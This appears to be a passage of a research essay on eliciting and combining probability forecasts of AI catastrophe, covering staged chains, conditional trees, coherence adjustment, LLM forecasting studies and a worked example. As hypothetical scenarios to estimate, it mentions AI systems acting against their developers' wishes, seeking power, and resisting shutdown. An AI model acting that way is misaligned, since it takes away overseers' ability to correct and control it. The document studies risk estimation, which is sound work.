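People often give ranges that are too narrow when an interviewer asks for a set confidence level, such as 90%. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce this overconfidence. The experts used their ranges in very different ways. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, although experts who disagree with the group might be expected to give wider ranges.

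To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value from that expert's range for each quantity and multiplied the values. Each result therefore used only one person's views, unlike the results of Bates's simulations of AI risk. A minority of very high results raised the average damage above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of the steps. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Carefully estimating the steps' probabilities alone would therefore leave much of the uncertainty.

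Nine experts were too few to cover all nine models, so they estimated the effects of AI only in the ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. When tested on the ransomware model, Claude gave step probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

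The models share several weaknesses with staged forecasts of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues asked for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, and argue that this is enough because an attack fails if any step fails. That works only if experts remember that every earlier step has succeeded, not just the previous one. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, a forecaster who considered only the previous stage would get 28% for four stages instead of the correct 33%. This is much closer than the 6.25% they would get by ignoring earlier stages altogether.

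Omitted paths are another problem. Engineers often add a "leak" term to such models to cover paths they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also warn that finer splitting has drawbacks. An expert who estimates the chance that hackers get into a network can draw on everything she knows about break-ins, including methods that a detailed list would miss. If she judges narrow steps, she and other experts may each imagine a different attack, and their combined answers may not describe any possible attack.

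Adding steps also creates more relationships to account for. Jackson and colleagues note that going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most current models assume independence. For example, the cyberattack models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

The answers are also hard to check. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot an implausible number, but not that the remaining numbers were accurate. Comparing a model's predictions with past attacks would be a better test, but victims often don't report attacks, and Jackson and colleagues point out that sources disagree widely about the damage. As more criminals use AI, researchers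 will find it harder to estimate how much damage would have occurred without it.

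## A procedure for eliciting catastrophic-risk forecasts

An interviewer can guard against both distortions by asking for the same probability in several ways and asking the forecaster to explain why her answers differ. Researchers have tested parts of the procedure proposed below on other kinds of questions, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the event, the deadline and the definition | Tested: AI surveys show that answers depend on the event described |
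| 2. Ask for a direct estimate before any story or list, on a scale that shows small probabilities | Order: inferred from experiments on other topics. Scale: one survey, which changed two things at once |
| 3. Ask for a short chain of conditional stages, with a description of the world at each one | Conditioning follows from the rules of probability; the descriptions are untested |
| 4. Ask for the reverse chain of what must go right | Inference |
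| 5. List non-overlapping paths and a residual, and describe good outcomes in equal detail | Inferred from experiments with doctors, search planners and students |
| 6. Show the forecaster where her answers disagree and let her revise them | Used in one study of AI risk, which did not test its effect on accuracy |
| 7. Report the result of every format as well as a combined figure | Inference |

### The event and the first answer

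The definition has to cover the cause as well as the damage. If terrorists use an obedient AI to design a virus, forecasters will disagree about whether the result is an AI catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used the 2022 tournament's definition, which counts extinction as caused by AI if it would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the year before. Extinction caused by the virus would count under this definition.

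The forecaster should give her direct estimate before reading any stories, because she can't undo their influence afterward. Before seeing any list, she should also write down every path she considered, so that the interviewer can later tell which ones were new to her.

To make small probabilities easy to express, the interviewer can first ask whether the chance is above 1 in 10, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower. The forecaster then picks a number within that range. Reference events should span the scale evenly, for example rolling a six (1 in 6), drawing the ace of spades (1 in 52), tossing ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024) and tossing twenty in a row (about 1 in a million).

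### The two chains and the list of paths

A chain of three to five stages is enough. The stages should be broad, so that few catastrophes can happen without them, and the interviewer should ask separately for the probability of a catastrophe that skips one. Before estimating the probability of each stage, the forecaster writes a few sentences about a world in which the earlier stages have happened, including what governments have done by then and which of her present beliefs turned out to be wrong.

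These descriptions are meant to make the forecaster condition properly. The experiment on the 1992 election suggests that supposing alone is not enough, but nobody has shown that writing a description helps. It might introduce the opposite bias, because the forecaster is writing a small story about a disaster. An interviewer with a large enough panel should ask only half the panel for descriptions and compare the two groups' answers.

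Training may also help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts brief instruction in how to represent and combine information, and their probabilities became more coherent. One simple way to structure a chain of stages is to imagine 1,000 futures, estimate how many include the first stage, and then estimate how many of those include the next.

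The reverse chain needs requirements that are all truly necessary. "Developers test their systems properly" is a poor choice, because humanity might survive bad testing. Dividing catastrophes by cause avoids this problem:

1. No AI system acting against its developers' wishes causes the catastrophe.
2. If so, nobody uses AI to cause it deliberately.
3. If both hold, AI does not cause it in any other way, such as by accident or by provoking a war.

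If any step in the safety chain fails, the catastrophe has happened, so no backup can make up for it. Cautious answers will still overstate the risk, as they do with any safety chain, so the interviewer should compare this chain with the other one. Half of the forecasters should answer the safety chain first.

The interviewer can prevent overlap between paths by asking which one causes the catastrophe first. The forecaster judges each path and the residual separately, then does the same for an equally detailed list of good outcomes. The second list shows whether judging the parts separately has inflated the total. If the bad outcomes add up to 14% and the good ones to 110%, the total exceeds 100% by 24 percentage points. Scaling every answer down in proportion would put catastrophe at 14/124, or about 11%. But this assumes separate judging inflated every answer by the same factor. If it added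 a similar number of points to each answer, as random error does to unlikely events, the small probabilities would still be too high after scaling. The forecaster should therefore revise the numbers herself.

An interviewer might ask an AI model to draft the lists, but *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It defines a crux as a factual question on which forecasts disagree and whose answer might change the conclusion. Models had to predict the cruxes of forecasts about 59 basketball games and 15 other events. They did worse than a random shuffle at matching the questions on which the forecasts actually differed. Models did better after reading one complete forecast, but they still missed many cruxes that emerged when the researchers compared several. A list from one prompt may omit paths in the same way, so it would be safer to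 generate many full forecasts and collect the paths that appear in them.

### Conditional trees

Unlike a chain, a conditional tree can include events that are not necessary for extinction. The forecaster gives a direct estimate of extinction, names events that would change it, and estimates how likely each event is and how likely extinction would be if it happened. These estimates determine how likely extinction must be if the event does not happen. Suppose she puts extinction at 5%. She gives a 20% chance to a serious incident in which an AI system resists being shut down, and would raise her estimate to 15% if it occurred. Futures with the incident then account for 0.2 × 15%, or 3 of her 5 percentage points. The other 2 points come from the 80% of futures without it, so her estimate for those futures must be 2.5%. A larger tree adds further events to each branch.

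McCaslin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for a direct estimate of the risk, then usually traced one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The interviews yielded 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, gave quick judgments on all 75, then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 that passed this screening. Eleven experts, who were much more worried, each answered a few of the 13.

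One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be restricting people's rights on a large scale in some country, for instance by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.25%, and on average they would multiply their estimates by about 13 if this happened. The experts started at 16.8% and would nearly double theirs.

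The researchers measured how informative a question was by calculating how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer was. The tree questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, based on the superforecasters' judgments (p = 0.025). But the most informative question in the whole set, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. The panel was tiny, so a single strong opinion could put a question near the top. The measure also reflects how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

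An interviewer can use a tree to find out what would change a forecaster's mind, but not to check whether her direct estimate is too high or too low, because the numbers on the branches must average out to that estimate. A tree that contains only warning signs resembles a takeover story, so the forecaster should name reassuring events as well.

McCaslin and colleagues' survey included a simple version of step 6. If someone gives extinction a 1% chance, an event a 10% chance, and extinction after that event a 20% chance, the last two estimates imply a 2% risk of extinction through that event alone, twice the overall estimate. The survey detected such contradictions and prompted people to revise their estimates. The researchers did not test whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

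### Coherence adjustment

When a forecaster can't or won't resolve a contradiction in her estimates, a statistician can use coherence adjustment, which replaces her answers with the closest set of numbers that obeys the rules of probability. The closest set is usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared changes. If she gives catastrophe 10% and no catastrophe 84%, the total is 6 points short of 100%, so the adjustment adds 3 points to each, for 13% and 87%.

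When the rules involve only addition and subtraction, the adjustment cannot increase the total squared error, whatever happens. It can still make an individual probability less accurate. Suppose there is no catastrophe and the original errors were 0.10 and 0.16, so their squares add up to 0.0356. After the adjustment both errors are 0.13, and the squares add up to 0.0338. The total has fallen, but the error in the probability of catastrophe, the number that readers of an AI forecast care about most, has risen from 0.10 to 0.13.

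Researchers also give more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) addressed how to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions, and later methods added these weights. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) applied them to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts adjusted without weights.

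Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people for extra judgments on related statements and used these to adjust and weight their answers. Adjusting and weighting improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that adjustment always improved accuracy, but the benefit of weighting varied and was weaker on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights.

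Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed two data sets in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to find out why coherence weighting works. In one, 58 students judged statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", "Buzz Aldrin was the first" and "either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first". In the other, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two fictional species of turtle. Compared with equal weights, coherence weights reduced the average error by at most 21.4% for the general-knowledge statements and 38.0% for the turtle questions.

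With the turtles, anyone who applied the rules correctly got the right answer, so coherence and accuracy went together. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong will answer all three moon statements coherently without trying, so there coherence is a sign of knowledge. Coherence was a clearer sign of knowledge when about 60 other questions separated the related statements, because people who were guessing couldn't easily remember their earlier numbers and match them.

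This is a reason to separate the formats, ideally over two sessions, and to compare the totals only afterwards. It also suggests that coherence weights would be risky for AI catastrophe. No forecaster knows the answer the way people know who walked on the moon, and a forecaster can be coherent for bad reasons. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. Someone who dismisses AI risk and gives every path 0% would also get full weight. It seems better to use the adjustment to find contradictions than to weight forecasters.

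### Linked questions and language models

Three studies from 2026 tested similar ideas on language models, and they do not support a general rule that more questions produce better answers.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. One model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges, which sum to 78.3%, but gave 81.7% to the two combined. The paper measured incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. To make the whole set coherent, at least one probability must change by as much as this profit, but none needs to change by more. The profit averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, and 20 points for the worst model.

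Adding questions that linked two stocks made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent by a further 0.24 points. More questions create more chances for a contradiction, but linked questions also reduced coherence when the number of questions stayed the same. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. Averaging five repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers less coherent. Step-by-step forecasting instructions did too, so giving a model the procedure described here could also make its forecasts less coherent.

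Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared asking a model for one number with asking for five weighted estimates. The results depended on the model and the task. When models were told an outcome and then asked how likely it had been, asking for five estimates raised GPT-OSS-120B's average error by 10.7 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the error on probability problems by 2.75 points, while using the weights in the calculation changed it by only about 0.05. In four of the tested set-ups, asking about a conjunction and its parts together helped, lowering the conjunction's probability relative to that of its less likely part by 2.3 to 3.4 points.

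In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) examined Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities. When they asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, Jev's answers added up to 114% on average. People's judgments of several outcomes also tend to total more than 100%. But Jev's estimate did not rise when they replaced "not this label" with the names of the other two labels, whereas support theory predicts that people's estimates would.

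These results concern stocks, text labels and short puzzles, and none of the three studies tested forecasts of catastrophe. Still, they suggest that researchers can't substitute a panel of models for a human panel when testing the procedure. A model that receives all the formats in one prompt may do the arithmetic that makes its answers agree. Presenting each format in a separate conversation would reveal more, and researchers should treat repeated answers from one model as a single opinion.

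### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that, before 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. Her chain concerns AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. She gives 80% to such powerful systems being possible, 60% to developers letting them act with little supervision, 40% to some of them then seeking power, and 30% to this causing the catastrophe. She adds 2% for all other paths. Her safety chain uses the three requirements listed earlier.

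| Format | Answers | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12% | 12% |
| Stages | 80%, 60%, 40%, 30% | 5.8% |
| Stages plus other paths | 5.8% + 2% | 7.8% |
| Safety chain | 97%, 95%, 96% | 100% − 88.5% = 11.5% |

Sorting the answers by cause reveals a problem other than wrong stages, even though the other two methods nearly agree. In the safety chain, deliberate misuse contributes 0.97 × 5%, or 4.9%, and accidents and wars contribute 0.97 × 0.95 × 4%, or 3.7%.

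| Cause | Stages plus other paths | Safety chain |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting against its developers' wishes | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Everything else | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Total | 7.8% | 11.5% |

Her two sets of answers differ on both causes, but in opposite directions, so much of the difference cancels out in the totals. The gap for "everything else" looks like the familiar effect of judging parts separately. She gave it 2% when it was left vague, but more than four times as much when the questions named misuse and accidents.

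The agreement between the direct estimate and the safety chain is also weak evidence, because random error raises both. Even with an error rate of only 2% in the noise model, correcting her answers would lower the safety chain's figure from 11.5% to 6.1% and the direct estimate from 12% to 10.4%. The 2% for other paths would fall to zero. The product of the four stages would hardly change, because errors on the likely and unlikely stages nearly cancel. However, her 30% for one of the stages may be too low if she did not fully imagine a world in which AI systems were already seeking power.

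The interviewer shows her both tables and asks for her reasons, without suggesting which figure to change. She rereads her description of the world before the final stage and notices that it includes several smaller incidents, which would have put governments on guard. She lowers her estimate for that stage from 30% to 25%, so the chain now gives 4.8%, and she changes the matching safety requirement from 97% to 95.2%. For misuse and accidents, she realises she had been picturing disasters with millions of deaths, while the definition requires more than 800 million. She now gives 2% to misuse, 1% to accidents and wars, and 0.2% to anything else. The new total is 8%, and she gives the same figure when the interviewer repeats the original question.

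If her description had shown governments ignoring the incidents, she might instead have raised the final stage to 45%. The chain would then give 8.6%, and adding the same 3.2% for other causes would bring the total to 11.8%. The agreement among her revised answers does not show that they are accurate, because she had seen the totals before she changed them. The interviewer should keep the original answers and her reasons alongside the new numbers. In a panel, forecasters could also compare reasons at this point and then revise in private, as the IDEA protocol prescribes.

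An automatic adjustment would have missed all of this, including the fact that she had forgotten the definition. Her direct estimate should equal the sum of the chain and the other paths, but it was 4.2 points higher. Minimising the squared changes spreads that gap evenly over the three numbers, giving 10.6% in total, 7.2% for the chain and 3.4% for other paths. This raises her estimate for other paths by 70%, although she gave no reason to change it. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes another measure of closeness for such adjustments, binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a change more when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Using it would put the total at just under 10% and other paths at about 2.5%.

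### Reporting the results

A report on a panel should give the median for each format before and after revision, along with how many people revised upwards and how many downwards. For a staged format, the organisers should multiply each person's stage probabilities together and take the median of those products, since multiplying the stage medians can mislead. If they also want a combined figure, they should choose the formula before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they expected.

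Publishing only the combined figure would conceal bias. In the example, the three original totals average 10.4%, a plausible number that hides the disagreement about causes. Averaging formats removes bias only if their errors cancel. If the right answer is 5%, a story that raises estimates to 8% and a chain that lowers them to 2% will average to 5%. But if the chain lowers them only to 4%, the average will be 6%, and readers won't be able to tell from that number that the story caused the error.

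Adding more people doesn't solve the problem of people avoiding extreme probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that this avoidance can carry over into group averages.

### A randomised test

Researchers could test the main formats on ordinary events that resolve within a year. One question might be whether a cyberattack will leave at least a million people in one country without electricity for 24 hours. Each participant would read one of three texts:

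- a plain summary of how such attacks work and how engineers stop them
- a story with the same facts, in which an attack succeeds
- a story of equal length with the same facts, in which an engineer notices the intruders and shuts them out

Participants would then answer in one of three ways: directly, through four stages plus a figure for other paths, or through a safety chain. This makes nine versions in all, and each person should see only one, because an earlier question can affect later answers. The researchers would do all the multiplication. Before the study, other people should check that the good and bad endings are equally plausible.

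| Comparison | Result expected if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|
| Story of the event, or summary (direct answers) | Higher after the story |
| Story of prevention, or summary (direct answers) | Lower after the story |
| Stages, or direct answer (after the summary) | Lower with stages, and too low for likely events |
| Safety chain, or direct answer (after the summary) | Higher with the safety chain when the event is unlikely |
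| Effect of a story on staged and on direct answers | Smaller on staged answers, if stages protect against stories |

The researchers could make these comparisons immediately to see whether the formats change people's estimates. To find out which format is most accurate, they would need outcomes, and many questions if the events are rare. Out of 400 independent events that each have a 5% chance, about 20 should happen, give or take four or five. Forecasts averaging 8% would predict 32, which is clearly too many. Forecasts averaging 4% would predict 16, which the test could not distinguish from the correct 5% forecast. Brier scores, a standard measure of accuracy, would make the comparison harder still, because the expected scores for constant forecasts of 8% and 4% would differ by only 0.0008. The study should therefore compare the average forecast with the share of events that happen. It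 would also need perhaps 100 questions about likely events, where multiplying the probabilities of stages should reduce accuracy most.

AI can now do much of the work of writing 500 questions, which would be slow by hand. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 varied questions about real events and to determine the answers several months later. If 900 participants each answered 50 questions, each of the nine versions of every question would get ten answers. At five minutes per answer, this would take 3,750 hours and cost about $94,000 at $25 an hour.

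Even a clear result about power cuts and elections might not apply to the end of civilisation. People have some experience of power cuts, and they can imagine the stages of an attack on a grid more easily than those of an AI takeover. If splitting these more familiar events into stages lowered estimates too far, it would be hard to trust the method for AI. Good results would give forecasters some reason to use it for AI, but wouldn't prove that it works there.

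### Cost and fatigue

In the full procedure, each forecaster gives about 20 probabilities, writes several descriptions and completes a round of revisions. This would probably take one or two hours, and trees take longer. McCaslin and colleagues call the labour required a main limitation of their method and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Four yes-or-no events produce 16 combinations, and the researchers asked only the superforecasters to work through them all. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate the resulting questions.

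Fatigue can distort answers as well as discourage people from taking part. A tired forecaster may fall back on round numbers, or choose stage probabilities that multiply to the direct estimate she remembers giving. Her answers would then agree across formats, and the interviewer would wrongly conclude that the wording had made no difference.

In a shorter version, each person gives a direct estimate and then answers in only one other format, chosen at random. This takes perhaps 20 minutes and still shows how the formats differ across the panel, but the interviewer can no longer ask one person why her own chains give different estimates. Organisers with a small budget could use the short version for most of the panel and save the full interview for a few people whose answers differ most.
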